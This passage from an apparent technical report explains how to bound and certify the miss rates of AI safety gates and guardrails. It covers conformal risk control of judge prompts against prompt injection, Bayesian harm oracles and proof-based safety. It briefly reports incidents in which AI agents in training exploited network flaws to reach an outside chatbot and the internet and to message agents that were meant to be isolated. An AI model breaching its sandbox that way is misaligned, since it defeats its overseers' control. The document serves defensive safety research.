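That is 11 times what the rate would be if the gates were fully independent. Adding a fourth or fifth gate with the same blind spot would barely help, since the combined rate can't fall below 1%.

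An operator could also choose gates that cover each other's weaknesses, which would make the combined miss rate lower than independence would predict. If three gates each miss 10% of the outputs they should block, those rates alone show only that the combined miss rate is between 0% and 10%.

Assuming that the gates' misses are independent saves a lot of testing. By the exact formula, 29 violations without a miss are enough to show that a gate misses at most 10%. If each of the three gates catches all 29, an auditor who assumes independence can multiply the three bounds to get 0.1%. Showing 0.1% directly would take about 3,000 violations, each stopped by at least one gate. Because the independence assumption replaces nearly 3,000 test cases, it needs its own evidence.

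#### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a defence with four layers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, these are:

- alignment, which means training the model itself to behave as its developers intend
- security and sandboxing, which restrict the files, tools and networks it can reach
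- blocking safeguards, which assess users' requests and the model's actions and stop dangerous ones
- monitoring and response, which detect unusual behaviour and let people investigate or intervene

OpenAI layers its safeguards so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone. During research, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment to prevent harm. For public use, it relies more on alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards. Someone who asks a public chatbot for disallowed information doesn't need to escape a sandbox, so multiplying four failure rates together would be wrong in that case.

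Monitoring may also detect a violation too late to stop the output. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a flaw in its network restrictions to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. The monitor may have prevented further harm, but the agent had already sent its questions, and a violation found after delivery still counts as a miss for an output gate.

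日本時事新聞 reports that after the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two layers that operate independently of each other. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds through a control in the infrastructure that runs the model. This control works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function, and output also stops if the control system itself becomes unavailable. These design features are good reasons to expect fewer shared failures, but they don't show how often two layers miss the same case, so nobody can derive a combined miss rate from them.

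A single component can undermine several protections. In OpenAI's July incident, agents used one internal software service both to message agents that should have been isolated from them and to reach the internet. OpenAI concluded that sandboxing alone can't contain highly capable models, and now monitors them in almost all uses. In Anthropic's eleven-month lapse, one setting similarly turned off both the blocking of weapons-related content and the logging of flags.

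Output gates that share no software can still fail together if they follow the same written policy. If that policy omits a type of harm, a trained refusal, a classifier and a human reviewer may all let it through. Attackers also make shared failures more likely, because they keep looking for a request that passes every layer.

Some combinations of checks probably share fewer failures. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes what the company calls "independent checks" against instructions hidden in web pages and emails. Classifiers scan the material before Gemini reads it, and model-level checks look for signs of manipulation. Because no detector catches every attempt, fixed rules outside the model also restrict which links it can open. Wording that fools a classifier doesn't directly affect a rule about web addresses. This makes independence more plausible than it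 would be for two similar classifiers, but only for links, because a link rule can't stop a harmful answer written as ordinary text.

To estimate what two layers catch together, an operator needs to know what share of the first layer's misses the second layer catches. Zhang and colleagues' 78% is instead the share of the stronger classifier's flags that self-assessment also raised. Self-assessment did find misuse that other methods had missed, so it catches some of the classifier's misses. To find out how much both miss, the operator would have to label a sample of conversations that neither method flagged.

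OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that OpenAI hasn't reached the standard of older safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It says that matching their rigor is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

#### Estimating what each guardrail contributes

*Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?* (Das Antar, Huan and Banovic) proposes a way to find which guardrails in a set are useful. The guardrails are instructions in a model's prompt, such as a rule to disregard some detail of a job application. The method includes each guardrail i in the prompt with probability θᵢ, and aims to find the probabilities that bring the model's outputs closest to what experts expect.

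The calculation starts with a prior, a distribution that represents belief before seeing the data. Here it centres on θ = 0.5, so the method initially favours neither including nor omitting a guardrail. It then compares the distribution of the model's outputs with the distribution in a dataset that reflects expert judgment. The measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

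posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) / D(expert outputs ∥ model outputs under θ).

A program takes 10,000 samples from this posterior. An average θ well above 0.5 for a guardrail suggests that including it helps, one well below 0.5 suggests that it does harm, and one near 0.5 suggests that it has little effect. The spread of the samples represents the uncertainty.

Trying every combination of ten guardrails on 1,000 records takes 2^10 × 1,000, or about a million, queries, so Das Antar and colleagues let users train a small neural network to imitate the model's answers on the task. They tested the method on rating résumés and predicting reoffending, and added decoy guardrails that it was supposed to reject. With the guardrails it selected, the model's predictions were closer to expert expectations than without them.

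The method doesn't give a bound on misses because it compares overall distributions, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If experts rate 50 of 100 résumés as good and the model approves the other 50, the distributions match even though every verdict is wrong. The method also uses the inverse of the divergence as a stand-in for a likelihood, instead of calculating how probable the data would be under each θ. A 95% posterior probability from this method therefore doesn't mean the same as 95% confidence in a Clopper–Pearson bound. The study doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

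An auditor can use a simpler calculation for separate gates in a chain. The auditor runs every gate on every violation in a random sample, including violations that an earlier gate would have stopped, and records all the verdicts. With 1,000 violations and the 1% blind spot from the example above, the first two gates would together miss about 18. The third would catch about seven of those, even though it catches 90% of violations on its own. But 18 cases are too few for a precise estimate, because seven out of 18 is compatible with a true share from about 17% to 64%.

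## Gates with a certified miss rate

The Clopper–Pearson bound applies to one gate that the developer fixed before the test. Operators usually have many versions to choose from, such as different thresholds or prompts, and want the one that blocks as little acceptable content as possible. Risk control is a group of statistical methods for making this choice without losing the guarantee. These methods return either a setting whose miss rate is at most α, with confidence 1 − δ, or no setting.

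*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as the average of a loss over the cases a system will handle. If a gate's loss is 1 for a violation that gets through and 0 for one it stops, the average loss over all violations is the miss rate. "Distribution-free" means that the methods assume nothing about what the traffic looks like or how good the model is, although the certification sample must come from the same traffic. Even a bad model can get a certificate, but probably only at settings that block a great deal.

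### Choosing a threshold

The procedure for a gate with an adjustable threshold follows *Learn then Test* (2021):

1. Fix α and δ before looking at any results. In this example, both are 5%.
2. Set aside a certification sample that played no part in building the gate, here 1,000 labelled violations and a similar number of acceptable texts.
3. List the settings to try, run the gate on the sample at each one, and compute an upper bound on its miss rate.
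4. Correct for the number of settings. The simplest way is to divide δ by it. With five settings, each bound has to hold at 99% confidence, so the chance that any of the five is too low is at most 5%.
5. Among the settings whose bound is no higher than α, deploy the one that blocks the least acceptable content. If none passes, deploy none of them.

With invented numbers, the results could look like this:

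| Threshold | Misses among 1,000 violations | Upper bound at 99% confidence | Over-blocking rate | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 1.9% | 6% | Yes |
| 0.4 | 18 | 3.0% | 2.5% | Yes |
| 0.6 | 27 | 4.1% | 1% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 36 | 5.2% | 0.4% | No |
| 0.9 | 70 | 9.1% | 0.1% | No |

The operator deploys the threshold of 0.6. Without the bounds, it might have picked 0.8, where the observed miss rate is only 3.6%.

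Dividing δ often makes each test stricter than it needs to be. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) instead tests thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, because a false certificate requires wrongly passing the first threshold in the order whose true miss rate exceeds α. If that threshold fails, the later ones are never tested. In the example, 0.8 would pass, since its bound at 95% confidence is 4.7%, and over-blocking would fall from 1% to 0.4%. The drawback is that one unlucky early failure rules out every later threshold.

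### Flags and coarse scores

Many commercial gates give operators no threshold to adjust. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) notes that a deployed gate often returns only a flag or a coarse severity level. An auditor can still bound the miss rate of a gate that returns only a flag, but if the bound is 12% and the target is 10%, the operator has no other setting to try. A scale with four severity levels, like Microsoft's, leaves only three useful cut-offs.

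OpenAI's moderation model returns numerical scores, so an operator could certify a threshold for it. Judge models are harder to certify because Anthropic's interface for Claude doesn't provide token probabilities, and OpenAI's doesn't provide them for its reasoning models.

A developer can ask a judge model to write down a probability instead, but models tend to reuse a few round numbers. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two general models to estimate the probability that an email was phishing, or meant to trick the recipient. Across thousands of emails, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different answers and GPT-4o gave 10. BERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, gave 1,176.

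They wanted to limit false alarms to 1% of legitimate emails, so their method bounds over-blocking and not misses. It uses conformal prediction, which ranks a new item against a calibration sample:

p(x) = (1 + number of legitimate calibration emails that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

The gate acts if p(x) is at most 0.01. With 2,000 calibration emails, it acts when no more than 19 score at least as high as the new one. The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration samples the researchers might have drawn. If scores had no ties, nearly half of these samples would give a true rate slightly above 1%. A guarantee with a separate δ is stricter because it limits how often the true rate exceeds 1%.

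The table counts both phishing and spam as emails that the gate should catch:

| Model | Different scores | Caught, ordinary threshold | Caught, conformal | False alarms, ordinary threshold | False alarms, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 93.8% | 87.5% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 88.7% | 56.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o lost more than a third of its detections because many emails share a score. The gate has to act on all emails with the same score or none, and the nearest cut-off that met the target was far stricter than necessary. Temperature scaling can't help because it changes the scores without separating tied emails.

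Claude's 4.0% with an ordinary threshold is too far from the 1% target to be chance, because the researchers chose that threshold using 1,705 legitimate emails. Ties probably explain this gap too, if the rule also acted on every email that scored exactly at the threshold. Some of the conformal method's advantage may therefore come from its careful treatment of ties.

More varied scores reduce the problem. When Bista and colleagues added some randomness to GPT-4o's answers and averaged three of them, the number of different scores rose from 33 to 105. The share of phishing and spam it caught under the conformal method rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, with about 0.5% false alarms in both cases. Averaging requires three calls to the model for every email.

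An operator who wanted to limit misses would calibrate on violations instead of legitimate emails. Coarse scores would then lead to more over-blocking.

### Certifying a judge model's prompt

If a judge model gives only a verdict, the operator can still change its prompt. Jawad and colleagues treat each prompt as a setting. Among the prompts whose miss rate they can certify, they look for the one with the highest benign pass rate, which is the share of acceptable texts it lets through.

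Their simpler method, CPS, has an existing program write 20 candidate prompts from training data. It then tests all 20 on the certification sample. With δ at 0.10, each prompt gets 0.10 / 20 = 0.005, so its bound has to hold at 99.5% confidence. To certify a miss rate of at most 10%, a prompt that misses nothing needs m violations, where

(1 − 0.10)^m ≤ 0.005, so m ≥ ln(0.005) / ln(0.9) ≈ 50.3.

The sample therefore needs at least 51 violations, or 72 if the prompt misses one. A single prompt chosen in advance would need only 22 with no misses, so trying 20 prompts more than doubles the requirement. Trying more prompts raises it slowly, because it grows with the logarithm of the number tried. For 1,000 prompts, the sample needs 88 violations with no misses.

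The target miss rate matters much more. Certifying a miss rate of at most 1% takes 528 violations with no misses, and certifying 0.1% takes 5,296. An operator could also set a separate limit for each kind of violation, so that good results on one kind can't hide failures on another. With four kinds and 20 prompts, there are 80 tests, and a 10% limit takes at least 64 violations of each kind.

#### Searching with feedback

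CPS fails if none of its 20 prompts is good enough. The researchers' other method, CRISP, uses the certification results to write better prompts. In each of up to 20 rounds, a language model rewrites the best certified prompt to let through more acceptable texts, and the most promising uncertified prompt to stop more attacks.

Using one certification sample over and over would normally ruin the guarantee, because the prompts would gradually adapt to the peculiarities of that sample. CRISP limits what the search can learn from it:

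- The program first computes a bound from the training data. If this is above α, it rejects the prompt without using the certification sample.
- Otherwise, it computes a bound from the certification sample too. If the bound from the training data is higher, the search receives only that one.
- If the bound from the training data is not higher, the search receives a rounded estimate based on the certification sample. This uses up part of a fixed allowance, and the search ends when the allowance runs out.

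Later checks must also hold at higher confidence levels. The search does not use the acceptable texts in the certification sample, so the program can still use them at the end to choose among the certified prompts.

#### Results

Jawad and colleagues tested both methods on prompt injection, using two judge models, two datasets and three limits, or 12 settings in total. Wherever a method certified a prompt, the miss rate on separate test data stayed within the limit. CPS found no prompt to certify in four of the 12 settings, while CRISP found one in all of them. The results for BIPIA, a dataset of outside material that sometimes contains hidden instructions, were:

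| Judge model | Limit on misses | CPS: miss rate | CPS: benign pass rate | CRISP: miss rate | CRISP: benign pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 10% | 6% | 84% | 2% | 58% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 20% | 12% | 86% | 11% | 86% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 30% | 25% | 88% | 20% | 86% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | none certified | none certified | 1% | 78% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 20% | none certified | none certified | 14% | 85% |
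| gpt-5.4-mini | 30% | 17% | 86% | 18% | 89% |

With gpt-4o-mini, the benign pass rate of CRISP's prompt rose from 58% to 86% as the limit went from 10% to 30%. The researchers present this as the benefit of accepting more risk. But CPS reached 84% at the 10% limit with the same judge model and data, so CRISP's 58% is due more to the particular search that produced its prompt than to the limit itself.

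Small samples explain some of CPS's failures. The other dataset, Deepset, had only 149 attacks in its certification sample, so at a 10% limit a prompt could miss at most five of them, or 3.4%, and still pass. The BIPIA sample had 903 attacks, so a prompt could miss about 7%.

A single split of the data can't show whether a certificate holds 90% of the time, so Jawad and colleagues drew new samples from BIPIA 50 times and ran CRISP on each. With a 20% limit, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 runs, and all 49 stayed within the limit on the test data. With a 30% limit, it certified a prompt in all 50 runs, and all 50 stayed within the limit. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the limits, which suggests that the method is stricter than necessary. However, the 50 samples overlap, so they are weaker evidence than 50 separate datasets would be.

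In two other tasks, the judge model screened responses, one for leaks of a confidential system prompt and one for private information. Both methods kept the miss rate within the limit, but 30% was the only limit tested. On private information, the starting prompt missed 52% of violations, while CPS's certified prompt missed 15% and passed 97% of acceptable responses. On leaks, even the starting prompt missed only 17% of violations, but it blocked most acceptable responses.

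These limits are loose for a gate against serious harm. Over-blocking is also high. If ordinary traffic resembled BIPIA, a benign pass rate of 86% would mean blocking about 1.4 million acceptable exchanges a day in the running example. Ordinary traffic probably doesn't resemble BIPIA, but in that case the certified miss rate wouldn't apply to it either.

### When a guard model defines the harm

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, certify the responses that a model and its gate produce together. As the model writes, a guard model scores the response at the end of each claim (roughly a sentence). If the claim scores as too risky, the program deletes it and has the model rewrite it. After too many attempts, the program changes the model's internal state a little so that the next attempt will differ more.

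On two public sets of harmful requests with attack text added, the average risk stayed below a 10% limit at every certified setting. The fastest version took under five seconds per response, while generating ten responses and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds.

The central weakness is the definition of risk:

risk = 1 − (the guard model's score for "safe").

C-SafeGen therefore bounds the risk that its own guard model assigns, but people could find much more harm in the same responses. The experiments used Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which missed 35% and 50% of harmful texts, respectively, in Hu's comparison. One of Hu's hard cases is a sentence that argues against letting disabled children into public schools. It contains no slur, and the general model OLMo-2-7B let it through. If a guard model gave such a sentence a low score, C-SafeGen would count it as low-risk.

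Kang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their basic method generates what the model would have generated anyway, minus everything the guard model rejects. That result makes it possible to estimate how much harm could remain. Suppose half of a model's possible answers to a prompt are harmful, and the guard model misses 35% of those and rejects 5% of the harmless ones, as Llama Guard 3 did in Hu's test. The harmful share of what users receive is then

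(0.5 × 0.35) / (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 27%.

The guard model would have accepted every one of these responses, and the certified risk could be close to zero.

Other evidence suggests that guard scores can be a poor substitute for human judgment. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) compared five guard models' scores with people's ratings of online comments. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Granite Guardian scored a toxic comment higher than a non-toxic one between 57% and 72% of the time, and ShieldGemma did so 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The guard models might match human judgment better on a chatbot's answers to plainly harmful requests, because their developers trained them to find clear policy violations and the sample contained many comments on which the human raters disagreed.

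The operator could avoid this weakness because the mathematics works for any loss between 0 and 1. People could label each response in the certification sample 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, which would give a bound on the share of responses that people would call harmful. The guard model would still steer the generation, but the human labels would be used to measure how well it worked. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate depends heavily on the quality of the classifier behind it.

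#### Average risk or every response

Kang and colleagues' main theorem reads as if it limited the risk of each response:

P[risk of the response ≤ bound] ≥ 1 − δ.

The proof supports a weaker claim than the one in the theorem. It relies on two standard inequalities, from Hoeffding and Bentkus, that limit how far the average of a sample can fall below the true average but don't limit individual values. The correct claim is therefore that the average risk over all responses is at most the bound, with confidence 1 − δ.

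The difference can be large. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 responses in the certification sample have a risk of 0% and the other 100 have a risk of 100%. The average is 10%, and the bound at 95% confidence is about 12%. Under a literal reading of the theorem, at least 95% of responses would have a risk of 12% or less. Only about 90% do, and the rest have a risk of 100%.

### How much a gate must withhold

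Some targets are impossible to meet without withholding a large share of all outputs. Kotte derives the minimum, known as the abstention floor, for systems that either release an output or hold it back. Let μ be the average risk if the system released everything, α the highest average risk allowed among released outputs, and w the share that the system withholds. The released outputs contribute at most α(1 − w) to the total risk. The withheld ones contribute at most w, since no output can have a risk above 1. So

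μ ≤ α(1 − w) + w, which gives w ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

Kotte's example is a language model with 72 billion parameters that picks out names of people, places and organisations in news text. Its base risk μ was 24%. For a target of 10%, the system has to withhold at least

(0.24 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 15.6%

of its outputs. A smaller model with a base risk of 42% would have to withhold at least 35.6%. No better statistical method or larger sample can lower these figures. They also assume that the system always withholds the worst outputs first, so a system with poor scores has to withhold more.

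Kotte studied extraction, question answering and classification, not moderation. The algebra also applies to an output gate, but its target is for the share of violations among released responses, not the miss rate. Suppose 240 of 1,000 responses are violations and a perfect gate withholds 156 of them. The other 84 make up just under 10% of the 844 released responses, so the gate meets the target. But it has released 84 of the 240 violations, a miss rate of 35%.

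On ordinary traffic the floor hardly matters, because violations are already rarer than almost any target. In the running example, a service with no gate would meet a target of 1 violation per 1,000 released responses, so an operator who reads "at most 0.1% harmful" in a certificate should check whether the percentage is a share of released responses or of violations. The floor matters for traffic that consists mostly of attacks, or for an error-prone model in a field such as medicine.

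Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, reliability score and target, with targets of 20% or less. The best of three methods certified only 80, largely because the models made too many mistakes. Its certificates were dependable on similar data. Across five random splits of the data, it issued 409 certificates, and the test data contradicted one.

### What voids a certificate

Certificates are much less dependable when the data change. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, for example moving from trivia questions to questions people had typed into a search engine. The system exceeded its 10% risk target in 14 of 16 such transfers. Base risks on the new data ranged from 40% to 84%, so to meet the target the system would have had to withhold at least a third of its outputs in the easiest case.

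A method that adjusts its threshold as it receives feedback also exceeded the target in 14 of the 16 transfers, at all seven adjustment speeds Kotte tried. A stricter monitor, which withholds any output whose risk it can't certify, never exceeded the target, but it has to be given the correct answer for every output, including those it withheld. Kotte proves that without such feedback, no method that releases anything can guarantee the target under arbitrary changes in the data. Gate operators seldom have that feedback for the exchanges their gates let through.

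A certificate can still be useful after traffic changes slightly. Bista and colleagues show that if the total variation distance between two sets of traffic is at most ε, the bound rises from α to at most α + ε. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sets. They state the result for false alarms, but the same argument works for misses. Suppose 5% of the violations on a service are of a kind that didn't exist when the operator collected the certification sample, and the mix of the others hasn't changed. A certified miss rate of 10% then becomes at most 15%, even if the gate misses every violation of the new kind. But the operator needs recent labelled violations to know whether the figure is 5% or 50%.

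Attackers who adapt to the gate's responses also void a certificate, since their messages aren't a random sample. In a separate test, Jawad and colleagues let an attacker try up to 100 rewordings of each of 30 attacks and counted an attack as successful if any version got through. A prompt from GEPA, a prompt-writing program that doesn't enforce a limit on misses, let through about 80% of the attacks. The prompt CRISP certified at a 10% limit let through no more than 7%.

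That is a good result, but 7% is only two of 30 attacks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20% at 95% confidence. The same prompt also blocked 42% of acceptable texts on BIPIA, so it does well partly because it blocks so much text overall. The researchers used one set of rewordings for all the gates, whereas a real attacker could adapt each attempt to the gate's earlier responses. They present the test as a check on robustness and state that the certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts.

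A change to the gate or to the model behind it can void the certificate, as it can any other test result. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the scoring model after any update, then collecting a fresh calibration sample and recomputing the threshold before deployment.

Frequent updates increase the amount of data needed for certification. If an operator certifies a new version every month with δ at 10%, the chance that at least one of the year's 12 certificates is false could be as high as 72%. To keep that chance at 10% for the whole year, the operator can divide δ by 12. With 20 candidate prompts and a 10% limit on misses, each month's sample then needs at least 74 new violations, and the chosen prompt has to catch all of them.

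## Guarantees that do not rest on test samples

Researchers have also proposed two kinds of guarantee that rely on other assumptions instead of a sample of labelled violations. One comes from a guardrail that calculates how likely an action is to cause harm. The other is a mathematical proof that a system stays within stated limits.

### A guardrail that calculates the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to consulting a committee. Each member has a different theory of the world, and every theory fits the evidence equally well. One theory is true, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the majority may overrule the one who is right. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest estimate of the probability of harm, that estimate can't be lower than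 the true probability.

In practice, some theories fit the evidence better than others, so the guardrail weights them with Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory).

P(theory) is the prior, and the left side is the posterior, the weight a theory has given the data. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction c of the sum of its own posterior and those of all theories ranked above it. It then blocks an action if any remaining theory gives a probability of harm above a fixed limit.

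The guarantee is that if c is less than δ × P(true theory), then with confidence at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | action, theory) among the theories kept.

The true probability of harm is no higher than the most pessimistic plausible estimate. The bound holds for all actions and times simultaneously, even if the observations aren't independent. It works because data produced by the true theory seldom count strongly against it. The chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

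Consider a chatbot that is about to recommend mixing two cleaning products. Theory A is that the mixture is safe, and theory B is that it gives off a dangerous gas. The numbers are invented:

| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm from the advice | 0.1% | 20% |
| Prior weight | 50% | 50% |
| Weight after some evidence | 90% | 10% |
| Weight after more evidence | 99% | 1% |

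For 95% confidence, c must be below 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, so the developer sets it at 2%. After the first evidence, theory B still has 10% of the weight. The guardrail therefore estimates the harm at 20% and, with a limit of 5%, blocks the advice. A guardrail that averaged the two theories would have estimated the harm at about 2.1% and released the advice. After more evidence, theory B's weight falls below 2%, so the guardrail drops it and releases the advice. This is a mistake if B is true, but the chance of ever dropping B is then at most 5%.

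The paper also proves a bound for a simpler rule, which uses only the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability. That rule requires independent data from an unchanging source. Its bound holds only once there is enough data, and the proof doesn't establish how much is enough.

Neither bound limits the miss rate. In the running example of 10 million exchanges a day, a 1% limit on the risk of each answer would permit an average of 100,000 harmful answers a day, although the service has only 1,000 violations a day. To promise fewer than 1,000 a day, the operator would need a limit below 0.01%. The guardrail would then have to block every answer whose risk exceeds 0.01% under at least one plausible theory, which could include a large share of ordinary medical or chemical advice.

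### A test with an exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game. A program chooses among ten slot-machine arms for up to 25 turns, and each arm's average payout depends on a hidden string of ten binary digits. The guardrail weighs 1,024 theories, one for each possible string. If a payout exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends, which puts reward in conflict with safety.

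Over 10,000 games per setting, the results depended heavily on c. When c was close to 0, the guardrail kept many theories and blocked nearly everything, so the program had few explosions and earned little. When c was close to 1, the guardrail seldom blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages the theories.

The guarantee covers only the most cautious end of this range. Each string has a prior of 1 in 1,024, so 95% confidence requires c below 0.05 / 1,024, about 0.00005. At larger values, the guardrail still overestimated harm more often than the theory required, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, it usually underestimated the harm when c was large. A theory of the real world would have far more than 1,023 alternatives and probably a much smaller prior, so a guardrail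 with the same guarantee would have to consider even less plausible theories.

### What the bound takes for granted

The true theory has to be on the list with a prior above zero. In the game, the researchers made sure of this by listing every possible string, but nobody can list every theory of how people might use a chatbot's answers.

The guardrail also needs the posterior, and calculating it exactly is usually impossible for a large set of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate it, but they acknowledge that the system proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. An operator would probably have to measure those mistakes on test cases, which brings back the problem of finding a representative sample.

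Somebody also has to define harm as an event that either happens or doesn't. The definition can be in ordinary language, and the guardrail can treat its possible readings as competing theories. For example, if a policy bans text that "encourages self-harm", the guardrail could keep both a narrow and a broad reading and act on the more cautious one. This handles vagueness better than a single fixed label, but the guardrail could block many outputs if many strict readings remained plausible.

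The data can also mislead the guardrail. The theories "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" make identical predictions as long as the records are complete. When some harm goes unrecorded, the second theory fits the data better. A guardrail trained on an operator's log of flagged exchanges could therefore learn to predict flags instead of harm.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build what it calls Scientist AI, a system that predicts events without pursuing goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a safety argument for it. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write rather than imitate it. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

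The predictor can then serve as a guardrail by comparing the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it:

increase = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold), where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)].

The rule withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold amount. A rise in the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1% increases the log-odds by about 2.3, as does a rise from 10% to 53%. The rule assumes that withholding is the safe choice, which may not be true for a person in a suicidal crisis. According to the paper, such cases need a separate analysis.

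The main theorem is about the training of the predictor, not about individual answers:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

A predictor is dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

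Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong predictions, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. The theorem itself assumes only that C is finite, so C could still be enormous. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions, but this claim depends on the arguments about C and R as much as on the proof.

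The theorem also doesn't cover much of what an output gate is meant to guard against, including deliberate misuse, hostile prompts, and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Even if all its premises hold, it doesn't guarantee any limit on how many weapon recipes reach users.

LawZero's design is incomplete. The paper lists requirements for turning ordinary text into suitable training data but doesn't give a finished method. In September 2026, the organisation secured 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany for research staff and computing, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the honest AI as something researchers were building.

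### A limit on filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some language models will respond to harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof uses specially constructed models, so it rules out a fast filter that catches every harmful prompt for every model. Such a filter could still have a low average miss rate on the violations that real users send to existing models.

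They prove a similar result for output filters and use both results to criticise Scientist AI. A guardrail as capable as the system it checks would avoid some of the difficulty, but they ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system. LawZero partly accepts this point in its plan, which would also let developers build agents around the predictor itself, with separate code that people can inspect choosing the actions.

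### Proof from a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of high-risk systems to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. They doubt that testing can supply one, and point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. Their alternative has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
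- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or calculates a bound on the probability that it doesn't

A customer-service bot that pays refunds illustrates all three. The specification is that no customer receives more than €100 a day. The world model is that a customer's daily total starts at zero and rises only when the bot's payment program sends money. The program pays a refund only if the new total would be at most €100. Since the total starts at zero and no payment can take it above €100, it never exceeds the limit. This proof holds whatever the language model writes, because the program checks every payment.

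The proof depends on the world model, however. If the company lets telephone staff issue refunds as well, the reasoning is still valid but a customer can now receive €150. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proven property holds over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With an ε of 0.1%, that is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000.

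### Proving where data can go

Information-flow rules offer a narrower guarantee that needs no model of the outside world. The developer marks some data, such as salary records, as confidential. Whenever a program combines data, the result takes the strictest marking among them. A final check releases only unmarked results to outsiders. If every step follows these rules, no marked data can reach an outsider through the program. Computer scientists call this property non-interference. For example, changing an employee's salary from €40,000 to €90,000 would not change any answer an outsider receives.

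The rules also block harmless text. If a language model reads one salary record before writing a reply, the entire reply counts as confidential, even if it says only "Thank you for your message".

In *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, Gupta (2025) claims to build such rules into existing language models. The system gives each token a trust level based on its source, with the developer's instructions at the top and web pages at the bottom. It then restricts attention, the mechanism that lets a model use information from other tokens when it processes each one. Gupta states a theorem that less trusted tokens can't influence the computation at more trusted ones, and reports that none of 346 attack prompts succeeded, compared with about half without protection. Response time roughly doubled in the reported results.

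The formula in the paper doesn't support that theorem. The theorem requires that less trusted tokens have no influence on trusted ones, but the printed formula stops trusted tokens from influencing less trusted ones and allows the reverse. Gupta's software may apply the restriction correctly, but the proof as printed doesn't show that it works.

Even a correct version would protect only the more trusted tokens. In Gupta's design, generated text inherits the lowest trust level of anything that came before it. A reply written after the model reads a web page therefore has the page's trust level, and the theorem doesn't prevent the page from influencing it. Gupta acknowledges that the system doesn't address attacks between sources at the same level.

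### Whether a proof can cover harmful advice

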